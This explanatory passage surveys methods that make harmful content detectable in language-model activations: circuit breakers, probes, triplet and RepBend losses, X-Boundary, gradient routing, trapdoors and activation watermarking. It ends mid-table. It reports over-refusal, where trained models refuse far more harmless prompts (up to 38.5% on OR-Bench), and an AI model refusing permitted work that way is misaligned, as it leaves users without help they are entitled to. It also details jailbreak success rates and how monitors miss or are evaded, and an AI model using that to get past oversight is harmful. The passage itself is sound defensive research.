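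Circuit breakers made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. The increase was much larger on harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent examination of the published models, reports that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on such prompts from OR-Bench. Tsatsos's probes showed the same pattern.

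### The trace in cosines and norms

To check whether rerouting had changed the activations as intended, Zou and colleagues ran a few harmful prompts through the original and rerouted models and compared their activations at several layers. Each prompt included the opening words of a harmful answer. The activations hardly differed at layer 5. From layer 10, the first layer to which they had applied the loss, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations fell sharply. In most of the examples, this happened while the rerouted model was still processing the supplied opening, before it generated any text.

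The norms (lengths) of the activations also often rose dramatically, although the rerouting loss does not depend on length. The two-dimensional example suggests why. Training can turn (3, 4) to a right angle by cancelling it and replacing it with something else, but it can also get close to a right angle by keeping (3, 4) and adding a large vector perpendicular to it. For example, adding (40, −30) gives (43, −26), which has a length of about 50 and a cosine of only 0.10 with the original. If this is easier to learn than cancelling each harmful activation separately, rerouting floods the model with large activations, much as RMU does. One of RMU's developers drew a similar connection in the comments on the informal research note, suggesting that "circuit breaking" might describe RMU better than "unlearning".

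The trace varies. In one Mistral example, which disguised the spelling of a key word, the breaker fired only after the model had begun to write. The cosines then fell slightly, while the norms in later layers rose steeply. Zou and colleagues report that a model under attack commonly starts a harmful answer, then lapses into nonsense before revealing anything dangerous. In another example, the norm rose clearly at layer 20 but not at layer 10. So a monitor that measured only the cosine, or only one layer, could miss some firings.

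Using the cosine in a monitor would also take more compute, because it requires running the original model on the same text, while the norm needs only the rerouted model. Zou and colleagues proposed a third option, a probe that detects when the breaker has fired. The system could then stop the response and tell the user that it flagged the request as harmful, instead of printing nonsense. They did not measure how often the probe would miss a firing or raise a false alarm, and their plots cover too few prompts to estimate either rate.

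Such a probe would have to be refitted, because rerouting has no predictable effect on the original probe's score. Suppose the original probe reads only the first component of the activation. Training could turn (3, 4) into either (4, −3) or (−4, 3), which satisfy the rerouting loss equally well. The probe's score would rise from 3 to 4 in the first case and fall to −4 in the second.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only that the breaker had fired, not harm. If breakers also fire on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probe would raise an alarm on each of them. The high refusal rate on OR-Bench suggests that this could happen often, although some of those refusals may have been ordinary ones. A monitor might also detect the firing without access to activations, because the text becomes incoherent. When Zou and colleagues counted the rerouted models' refusals on WildChat,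 they looked for refusal phrases and also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Reading the activations can reveal the firing earlier, before the incoherent text appears.

### Rerouting compared with plain probes

Harmful activations are also detectable without rerouting, so Zou and colleagues tested a probe as an alternative. They trained it to recognise harmful activations in the unmodified model and stopped the response if it flagged any token. They used the same two sets of examples as for rerouting and tried both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. The probes read layer 16 of Mistral and the final layer of Llama 3.

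For a fair comparison, the probes' thresholds were set so that about the same share of WildChat requests was refused with probes as with rerouting. The attack figures below are averages over five conditions: plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, and three automated attacks.

| Defence | Mistral: everyday requests refused | Mistral: average attack success | Llama 3: everyday requests refused | Llama 3: average attack success |
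|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 2.0% | 80.4% | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe added | 3.6% | 17.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Nonlinear probe added | 3.6% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 3.4% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

These averages come from the five individual results. For the linear probe on Mistral, those results average 17.2%, but Zou and colleagues report 19.0%.

Plain probes provided most of the benefit of rerouting. On Mistral, the nonlinear probe cut the success rate of harmful requests by about 66 percentage points, compared with 69 for rerouting. The probe did better than rerouting against two kinds of attack, including handwritten jailbreaks, which succeeded 5.2% of the time with the probe and 6.8% with rerouting. Rerouting had its clearest advantage on requests with no attack, which succeeded 4.9% of the time with rerouting and 12.5% with the probe. On Llama 3, rerouting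 did better in all five conditions.

The probe figures also give a rough evasion rate. A probe doesn't change what the model writes, so the attacks that still succeed are the harmful responses it failed to flag. For the nonlinear probe, that is 14.3 out of 80.4 on Mistral, or 18%, and 6.8 out of 32.6 on Llama 3, or 21%. For the linear probe, the rates are 21% and 28%. The rule that a single token is enough to stop a response may be part of the problem. A harmless 300-token response has 300 chances to trigger a false alarm, which forces the threshold up. The moving-window probe that Guan and colleagues tested avoids this by averaging over 16 tokens.

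The comparison probably favors the probes. As Zou and colleagues point out, the attackers did not know about the probe and did not try to evade it. By contrast, some of the attacks on the rerouted model optimized their input using that model itself. The thresholds are based on only 500 everyday requests, so a refusal rate of 3.6% means 18 requests. The matching also did not cover harmless prompts that sound dangerous, on which rerouting performed poorly.

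The researchers suggested using rerouting and a probe as two layers of defence. The most informative test of this combination would apply one probe to the rerouted model and another to the original, then compare how often harmful text evades each probe at the same false positive rate. This would show whether rerouting makes harmful text easier to detect or just makes it harder for the model to produce.

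### Later measurements of the trace

No published work appears to have used the circuit breaker's trace as an alarm or measured how reliable such an alarm would be. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning also leaves persistent traces in a model's behaviour and activations. They used these to tell whether a model had undergone unlearning, which doesn't reveal whether a particular answer is forbidden.

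The closest measurement comes from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), which compared Llama 3 with and without circuit breakers. The researchers plotted activations from 2,400 examples in each of Zou and colleagues' two training sets, along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The harmful and harmless activations were only marginally separate in the original model, but formed two distinct groups in the model with circuit breakers. So harmful activations seem to end up in a recognisable region, although the loss never required it.

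Rerouting made an existing difference in the activations more prominent but barely improved a probe's accuracy. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on the full activations, accuracy was 99.7% on the original model and 99.9% on the rerouted one. The plots can suggest a much larger improvement because they show only two directions, which captured 6.7% of the variation in the original model's activations. A probe can also use the rest.

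Even that small improvement is uncertain. The probes read layer 31 in the original model but layer 20 in the rerouted one. The examples came from the same data used to train the breaker, which gave the rerouted model an advantage. The train-test split also seems to have been by token, which would let parts of the same answer appear in both sets. Accuracy on such examples doesn't show how either probe would perform at a strict false positive rate on new kinds of text.

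The probe did much worse on a harder test. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations in which a harmful answer emerged gradually over several messages and the breaker failed to stop it. They kept the final answer fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model was given. As they included more, the probe generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and with the whole conversation included, the activations looked more like harmless ones. The trace was therefore weak where the breaker had failed and a monitor would have been most useful. The probe on the original model weakened in the same way, so rerouting had not made these answers any easier to catch.

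## Can training push harmful and harmless states further apart?

The rerouting loss doesn't measure how far apart harmful and harmless activations are. Three methods published in 2025 add terms that gather harmful activations together, push them further from their original positions, or keep them away from harmless ones. The methods were designed as defences against jailbreaks, so most of the evidence is about how often attacks succeed. The extra distance would help a monitor only if it also made the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless text overlap less.

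### The triplet loss

A triplet loss penalises the model unless one activation is closer to a second than to a third by at least a set margin. Researchers first used it for tasks such as face recognition, where two photographs of the same person should get more similar vectors than photographs of different people.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, make one such comparison for harmful text and another for harmless text:

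harmful loss = ReLU(d(h_new, m) − d(h_new, h_old) + harmful margin)

harmless loss = ReLU(d(h_new, h_old) − d(h_new, m) + harmless margin)

Here d is a distance, h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and trained models, and m is the average of the new harmful activations in the current batch. The first loss pulls harmful activations towards m and away from their old positions. The second keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from m. A third term, a KL penalty, keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless text close to the original model's.

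In a toy example, two harmful activations start at (3, 4) and (3, 6), and a harmless one stays at (0, 1). The distance d is Euclidean, the harmful margin is 5, and the harmless margin is 8.

| Stage | Harmful activations | Harmful average | Distance of each from average | Distance of each from old position | Harmful loss | Distance from harmless activation to harmful average | Harmless loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
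| Start | (3, 4), (3, 6) | (3, 5) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Midway | (6, 0), (6, 2) | (6, 1) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| End | (9, −4), (9, −2) | (9, −3) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |

At the start, the harmful loss is 1 − 0 + 5 = 6 and the harmless loss is 0 − 5 + 8 = 3. Simko and colleagues weight the harmful loss by 0.4 and the harmless loss by 0.5, so their weighted sum is 3.9. The sum falls to 1.4 midway and to zero at the end. The harmless loss falls to zero even though the harmless activation never moves, because the harmful group moves away from it.

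The two harmful activations in the example are as far apart at the end as at the start, and once the loss is zero, nothing moves them closer together. A harmless activation could also move directly away from the harmful average without increasing its loss, since both distances in that loss would grow equally. Only the KL penalty would counteract this, and only if the move changed the model's output. So training can increase the gap between the groups while also letting each group spread out.

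In the real training, d adds ordinary distance and cosine distance with equal weight, and the margins are 1,500 for harmful text and 500 for harmless text. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so ordinary distance has to make up almost all of each margin. The easiest way to satisfy these margins may be to make harmful activations very long, as rerouting often does by accident.

Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples. The table gives attack success on Llama 3 for two methods, one that optimises the text of the prompt and one that alters the model's input vectors directly. Two automated judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, decided whether the input-vector attacks had succeeded.

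| Training | Optimised prompt (HarmBench) | Altered input vectors (HarmBench) | Altered input vectors (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Triplet loss, no term separating harmless from harmful | 1.4% | 78.0% | 7.3% |
| Full triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Full triplet loss with adversarial examples | 0% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

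The judges disagree because HarmBench's judge often counts a reply as harmful based on its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. The researchers produced the adversarial examples in the last row by inserting a small trained module that pushed the model towards harmful answers. The resulting activations reflect actual compliance, not an approaching refusal.

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether training included the term that pushes harmless activations away from harmful ones. The term made little clear difference. The attacks on input vectors covered only 41 harmful requests, so the StrongREJECT figures correspond to three successes without the term and five with it. Most of the improvement over circuit breakers on that measure seems to come from the other terms. Attacks succeeded far more often on Mistral, where the full method was only slightly better than circuit breakers.

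General ability barely changed. Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 74.3%. But Simko and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they warn that the model may become incoherent when it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

### Representation Bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, reward distance without setting a limit. Their method, RepBend, minimises

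loss = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β·(average cosine similarity) + γ·KL

The vector v_s is the change in a safe activation since training began, and v_u is the change in an unsafe one. The first term of the loss keeps safe activations in place. The second term has a minus sign, so the loss keeps falling as unsafe activations move further from their old positions. The third term makes activations for harmful requests point in similar directions. The fourth is a KL penalty on safe text.

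The triplet loss stops falling at its margin, but RepBend's loss keeps falling the further an unsafe activation moves. With α = 1, moving the activation by 10 lowers the loss by 10, and moving it by 1,000 lowers the loss by 1,000. The developer therefore has to choose when to stop training. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the results can be sensitive to the weights on the loss terms.

The cosine term may make it harder for a monitor to distinguish harmful answers from refusals. It averages over pairs of activations from harmful requests, some followed by harmful answers and others by refusals, so training draws both kinds of activation towards a common direction.

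RepBend was a strong defence. Across eight kinds of attack, it reduced average success from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3. The published circuit-breaker models allowed 11.7% and 8.0%. The effect on harmless requests that sound harmful varied by model and test:

| Model | XSTest answered, before | XSTest answered, after | WildJailbreak benign answered, before | WildJailbreak benign answered, after |
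|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.8% | 84.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 84.1% | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.7% | 70.3% | 98.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 99.6% |

The published circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 answered only 52.4% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts. That comparison favours RepBend because RepBend's training data came partly from WildJailbreak. XSTest similarly favours circuit breakers, because Zou and colleagues included it in their retain set.

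The two teams also disagree about how much the training reduces general ability. Yousefpour and colleagues report that Llama 3's average over eight tests fell by 1.2 points. Simko and colleagues tested the published RepBend model and found that its GSM8K score had fallen from 75% to 49%.

### X-Boundary and harmless requests near the line

Some harmless requests resemble harmful ones closely enough for safety training to disrupt both. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, give the example of asking how methamphetamine harms the body. They call such requests boundary-safe, and their method combines three losses:

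- The *erase loss* is the rerouting loss, applied to harmful answers.
- The *retain loss* keeps the activations for ordinary conversation, refusals and answers to boundary-safe requests close to where they were.
- The *separate loss* is ReLU(cos(r_new, b_old)), where r_new is the activation for a refusal of a harmful request and b_old is the original activation for a helpful answer to a boundary-safe one.

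The separate loss acts on refusals because Lu and colleagues expect the other two losses to move most harmful activations into the same region as refusals. If a harmful answer's activations stay outside that region, training does not directly push them away from those of harmless text, even though such answers are the most important for a monitor to catch.

Lu and colleagues trained mainly against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that the circuit breaker's trace was weak for this kind of attack. On Llama 3, X-Boundary reduced the success rate of one such attack from 58.5% to 16.5%. Circuit breakers trained on the same multi-message examples did equally well but refused many more harmless requests.

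The researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows the share of harmless requests refused, averaged across their four over-refusal tests.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Rerouting with multi-message examples | 34.8% | 31.0% | 45.6% |
| Boundary-safe examples added | 19.8% | 19.4% | 28.2% |
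| Separate loss added (full X-Boundary) | 14.8% | 11.9% | 19.8% |

Adding boundary-safe answers to the retain set accounted for between 60% and 75% of the reduction, and the new separate loss accounted for the rest. On Mistral, the success rate of another multi-message attack rose from 11.5% to 30% with the extra examples alone, and adding the separate loss brought it back down to 13.5%.

A developer could train an ordinary probe on the same boundary-safe examples without changing the model. Lu and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so their results don't show that a monitor needs the separate loss. In reasoning models, X-Boundary turned harmful reasoning into gibberish. Lu and colleagues used a simple monitor with hand-written rules to detect it, stop the reasoning and substitute a refusal. This monitor checks the model's text, not its internal states, and they don't report its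 false positive rate.

### Does more distance mean better detection?

A larger gap between group averages helps a monitor less if the scores within a group also spread out. In the bell-curve example from the first section, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raised the share of harmful cases caught from 37% to 95%, because both groups kept a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of the harmful scores had instead risen to 3, the monitor would have caught only 71%.

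None of the three papers reports how much harmful text a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate. Their evidence of separation consists of plots and average distances:

- Simko and colleagues measured how far harmful activations had moved from their old positions, but not how far they were from harmless ones.
- Yousefpour and colleagues compared 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The average distance between the groups grew in later layers, and so did the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. The second result is more relevant to detection, but they didn't convert it into error rates. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, one of the training sources.
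- Lu and colleagues showed clearer groups in a two-dimensional map and larger angles between average activations. The map used t-SNE, a technique that preserves which points are neighbours but can distort the distances between groups.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), a study of reasoning models, reports that training moved the centre of a group of safety-critical prompts 4.985 units further from a fitted boundary in Qwen3-32B. Without the group's spread, we can infer little from that number about how many prompts a monitor would misclassify.

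There may also be little separation left to gain. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that three base models with no safety training separated harmful from benign prompts with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained versions. Much of the distinction evidently comes from pretraining. A developer who wants more separation can also leave the model unchanged and train the detector instead. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) applies a contrastive loss to a separate text encoder, pulling harmful prompts towards each other and away from benign ones.

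Nobody has shown that the wider separation extends to new kinds of harm. Simko and colleagues came closest by testing the same kinds of harm in new formats. They rewrote 159 harmful requests and answers with random capital letters or in one of five other languages, then compared how far training had moved the model's internal states for the rewritten and original versions. For each request, they kept the rewritten version whose states had moved least. On average, those states moved 80% as far as the original's with the full triplet loss, compared with 63% for circuit breakers.

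Yousefpour and colleagues classed seven of their eight attack tests as unlike the training data, but on those tests they measured compliance rather than the separation between harmful and harmless states. A direct test would leave one category, such as malware, out of training and then compare probes on the original and trained models, with both probes set to the same false positive rate on harmless requests about computer security. These measurements are not difficult. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which studies a different kind of training, reports the AUROC of refitted probes.

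### Confining a capability to part of the network

Gradient routing separates content by controlling which weights learn from it. During ordinary training, a backward pass sends signals through the network that determine how each weight should change to reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies these signals by masks that depend on the training example. A mask of 1 lets a signal through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The forward pass, which produces the model's output, stays the same.

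In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. The masks directed learning about the digits 0 to 4 into the first 16 numbers and learning about 5 to 9 into the other 16. A separate decoder given only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4.

Cloud and colleagues directed a 303-million-parameter language model's learning about the token "California" into a single component of the activation in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that component also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the masks had never applied to them. The researchers call this absorption. Once part of the network learns a useful feature, that part also helps predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the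 network to learn from.

Absorption may help a monitor catch dangerous documents that nobody labelled, because a module that learns about weapons from a few labelled documents may respond to those too. But the module might also respond to ordinary chemistry, just as the California component responded to Texas, and cause false alarms. Cloud and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when such a module is strongly active. They tested removal and steering, but did not measure the alarm's false positive or evasion rate.

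The removal results show that routing can confine knowledge to chosen neurons. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers directed 20 virology-related tokens into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. They then deleted those neurons, repaired the model with ordinary text and retrained it briefly on two biology documents. Its prediction loss was still 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology text, compared with 0.032 on general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the loss calculation hardly changed the biology figure, so the neurons held knowledge beyond those words.

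In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version. Labelled examples of the target topic update only the reserved weights, and labelled examples of other topics train the model with those weights switched off. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. In small models, unlabelled examples of the target topic still mostly updated the reserved weights, and less of their content leaked into the other weights as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

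Later work has tried larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each dangerous subject a small module that the developer can switch on or off for different users. Its models have up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not applied the method to its production models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes learning into small modules added to a frozen model, so the model does not have to be pretrained from scratch. The frozen model has 8 billion parameters in the reinforcement learning experiments and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Both methods work by switching modules off, so a monitor would be useful mainly for users whose modules stay on.

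### Making internal state more readable in general

Training without any examples of harm might also make activations easier to interpret. An informal 2026 experiment tested this with small transformers that moved around a grid. Their input included only the nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to infer their position from the history. The experiment checked whether a linear probe could identify the exact square from the activations.

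With ordinary next-token training, the probe was right about 71% of the time. Training the model to predict further ahead raised this to about 95%. One of the objectives came from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which trains a model to predict its own next activation. This is meant to make each activation a *belief state*, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full history does. Two objectives that train the model to predict several future tokens worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from predicting further ahead in general.

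A nonlinear probe also failed to recover the missing positions from the ordinary model, so looking ahead had added information rather than just rearranging it for a linear probe. The gap was larger in models four times the size. An agent must track similar facts over time, such as whether a user has withdrawn permission for an action, and a monitor could check such a fact before the agent acts.

The experiment's author doesn't claim the result applies to deception or hidden goals. A model might have an incentive not to represent those openly, and predicting ahead doesn't encourage it to expose them. Probes also need labelled examples of the fact being detected. The author hasn't yet repeated the test with agents that use software tools.

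*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers wanted the model's written reasoning to reveal more about its answer. Their reward compares an answer's probability after the model's own reasoning with its average probability after several samples of reasoning about the same question. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.1, divided by the answer's length in tokens. To discourage the model from inventing a private code, a penalty limits how much training can change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning.

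The training also made activations more informative, although the reward never used them. A linear probe looked at partly finished reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, rose on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 74.1% | 77.1% |
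| SORRY-Bench | 68.5% | 73.6% |

Rewarding longer reasoning instead did not produce the same gains. These accuracies are still far too low for a usable alarm. At 80.2% accuracy, if the errors were evenly divided between safe and unsafe cases, about one safe case in five would raise a false alarm. Anwar and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark and tested it on held-out questions from that benchmark, so the gains may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of harm.

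## Can training attach a chosen signature to forbidden content?

With circuit breakers and the separation losses, training determines where harmful activations end up, so a developer has to look for them afterwards. A developer can instead choose the pattern first and train the model to produce it. Security researchers tried this on image classifiers before anyone applied it to chatbots.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

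Attackers can fool an image classifier with an adversarial example, an image with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier mislabel it. They search for these changes by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in whatever way most raises the probability of the label they want. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) accepted that such searches would succeed and tried to control which weakness attackers would find. They planted a *trapdoor*, a weakness that was easier to find than the classifier's natural ones and whose activations they already knew.

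To plant a trapdoor for one label, they took random training images, blended a small pattern into each, and gave all of them that label. In one version the pattern was a square of 6 by 6 pixels in the bottom right corner, mixed in at 10% strength. A pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. They then trained the classifier on both kinds of image:

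loss = error on ordinary images + λ × error on images with the pattern

where λ sets how much the second error counts. The finished classifier handled ordinary images normally but gave the chosen label to more than 97% of images with the pattern. Attackers install backdoors in models in much the same way. The difference is that here the defender knows the trigger.

Next, the researchers computed the trapdoor's signature by averaging the activations just before the classifier's final step over many images with the pattern. Their monitor computes the cosine between a new image's activation and this signature, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Adversarial images clearly stood out on this measure only when the classifier had a trapdoor, because the attacker's search had ended near the planted weakness.

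Shan and colleagues tested six attack methods on four tasks, from reading handwritten digits to recognising 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for a single label, the monitor detected between 93.8% and 100% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate. With a trapdoor for every label, it detected at least 94.0% at the same false positive rate and at least 88.3% at a 2% rate, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04%. They proved mathematically that an input whose activation resembles the trapdoor's will fool the classifier, but not that every successful attack must produce a similar activation. Attacks designed to avoid trapdoors later defeated the basic version of the defence.

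### Traps for attacks on text

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, applied the idea to text classifiers. They were defending against an attack that finds one short phrase that changes the classifier's decision when added to almost any text. Adding two words cut one film-review classifier's accuracy to below 2%. They planted up to five trapdoor words for each label, then trained a small separate network to recognise the effect of these words on the classifier's last layer. Searching the text for the planted words would have missed attacks that used similar words. Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, the detector usually reached an AUROC of 0.99, with an average false positive rate below 1%.

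*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 rare "trap tokens" to defend chat models against attacks that append an optimised string of tokens, a suffix, to a harmful request. One loss term makes a suffix with a trap token score better in the attacker's search than the same suffix without it. Another makes suffixes with trap tokens unlikely to produce the harmful answer. The search should then either stall or end on a suffix that contains trap tokens, which the monitor counts in the prompt.

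Across three models and five attacks, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 53% to 8.3%. The monitor traced 109 of the 124 remaining successful jailbreaks, so only 1% of attempts both succeeded and went unnoticed. Most of the protection therefore came from blocking attacks rather than recognising them. The monitor traced all 91 successes from one type of attack but only 18 of the 33 from the others. The false alarm rate on harmless text averaged 0.23% for two of the models but was 4.95% for the third, Vicuna, where the monitor had to match strings of characters instead of whole tokens.

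A trapdoor marks a method of attack rather than the forbidden content. Du and colleagues state that their tracing works only for suffix attacks, so a person who gets the same harmful answer through role-play leaves no trap tokens. A signature that detects both kinds of attack has to depend on what the model writes.

### Drawing a secret direction

Training can put a concept in a chosen place with very few labels, at least in small networks. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it, so that the concept "red" clustered around a chosen point. They labeled fewer than 0.1% of examples and left the positions of other concepts unconstrained. They aimed to suppress or delete the concept, but a monitor could use its known location just as well.

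*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with forbidden content in a language model. Its watermark is in the model's activations, where users cannot see it, whereas AI watermarks are usually statistical patterns in the generated text.

The method starts with a secret key, a number that seeds a random number generator. For each chosen layer, the generator draws a vector w with as many components as an activation, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose activations have 3,584 components.

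A direction drawn this way has no connection with harm until training creates one. Aremu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because anyone with a copy of the base model can train a probe to find its natural direction for harmfulness, but nobody can find w in the base model. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure when everything except the key is public. They wanted to hinder attackers who practise on their own copy of a monitor, and prompts that evaded one key did work less well against others.

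The method also relies on a fact about geometry, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states as "two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always almost orthogonal" (at right angles). *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. If u and v are random directions of length 1 in d dimensions, rotating both together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until u is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle is then the first component of v. The squares of v's components add up to 1 and no component is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine therefore has a size of about 1/√d.

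The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. In three dimensions that is 0.58, and random directions often lie close together. With d = 3,584 it is 0.017, about one degree from a right angle. The same holds for any fixed activation and a newly drawn key w, so activations have almost no component along the key before training. Even a cosine of 0.2 would then be twelve times the typical size. Two different keys will also hardly overlap, so each policy can have its own.

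### The training loss

Let c_t be the cosine between the activation at token t and the key direction w. If the developer has chosen several layers, c_t is the sum of their cosines. The loss adds up the following over the tokens of a response:

harmful response: KL_t − λ · r_t · c_t

harmless response: KL_t + λ · r_t · c_t

KL_t is the KL penalty at token t, which is zero if the model's output probabilities haven't changed. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark, and r_t is a weight between 0 and 1. Because of the opposite signs, training moves harmful activations towards w and harmless ones towards −w.

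The example below takes one token with r_t = 1 and λ = 5, the strength that worked best.

| Token | Cosine with w | KL penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, output nearly unchanged | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Harmful, output badly changed | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, output nearly unchanged | −0.4 | 0.1 | −1.9 |

Training favours the second row over the first because the watermark lowers the loss by more than the small change in output raises it. The third row has the same watermark, but its loss is higher than with no watermark.

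The KL penalty covers harmful text as well as harmless text. In the triplet loss and RepBend, it protects only harmless text, because those methods are meant to spoil harmful answers. Here, training discourages any change to what the model writes, even when that is a working recipe for something dangerous. The watermark therefore doesn't make the model safer by itself, and the developer still needs refusals or another way to prevent harm.

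RMU, the older unlearning method, also pushes hazardous activations towards a random vector, but the resulting answers are incoherent. RMU and rerouting try to keep harmless activations unchanged, whereas activation watermarking moves them too, which can widen the gap between harmless and hazardous activations. The model's output can stay almost the same if later layers make little use of the direction w, which is more likely if w is random than if the model already uses it.

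The weight r_t concentrates the watermark on the later part of a harmful answer, because the opening is often ambiguous and harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. Aremu and colleagues used a version of Qwen3Guard that judges text token by token to mark where each harmful training response first became unsafe. Tokens before that point don't count towards the loss. The weight then rises linearly from 0 to 1 at the last token, so if the harm starts a third of the way through a 300-token answer, the 200th token has a weight of about 0.5. In harmless responses, the rise begins at the first token.

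They trained for one pass through responses from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers labelled harmful or harmless. Training took about four hours on one GPU. The best of the 72 settings they compared used a low learning rate and a watermark at layer 23, about four fifths of the way through the network. Weighting later parts of the response more heavily consistently gave a higher AUROC than equal weights. They describe the method as distilling a text monitor into the model's activations, which also carries over any mistakes in the labels.

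### From cosines to an alarm

To score a finished response, the monitor takes a weighted average of its cosines:

score = (sum of r_t · c_t) / (sum of r_t)

Nobody has marked where the harm starts in a new response, so the weights now rise from the first token to the last. For a toy response of four tokens with cosines of −0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.575 and the weights add up to 2.5, so the score is 0.23, compared with 0.125 for a plain average.

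The researchers set each key's threshold once, before testing any attacks. For a 1% false positive rate, they scored a separate set of harmless responses and chose the value that 1% of the scores exceeded. Like an ordinary probe, the monitor adds very little computation.

Averaging makes the score steadier but can hide a short harmful passage. If a fifth of the tokens have a cosine of 0.4 and the rest have −0.4, the average is −0.24, which looks harmless. Aremu and colleagues report occasional misses of this sort when harmful material is sparse or part of a story. Guan and colleagues' moving window might recover some of these cases, at the risk of more false alarms.

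### Detection on four kinds of jailbreak

The researchers rewrote the unsafe prompts from XSTest using four existing families of jailbreak. They did not adapt the attacks to the monitors. They compared the watermark with two text guards and with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. Each cell in the table gives the evasion rate at a 1% false positive rate, followed by the AUROC.

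| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Activation watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
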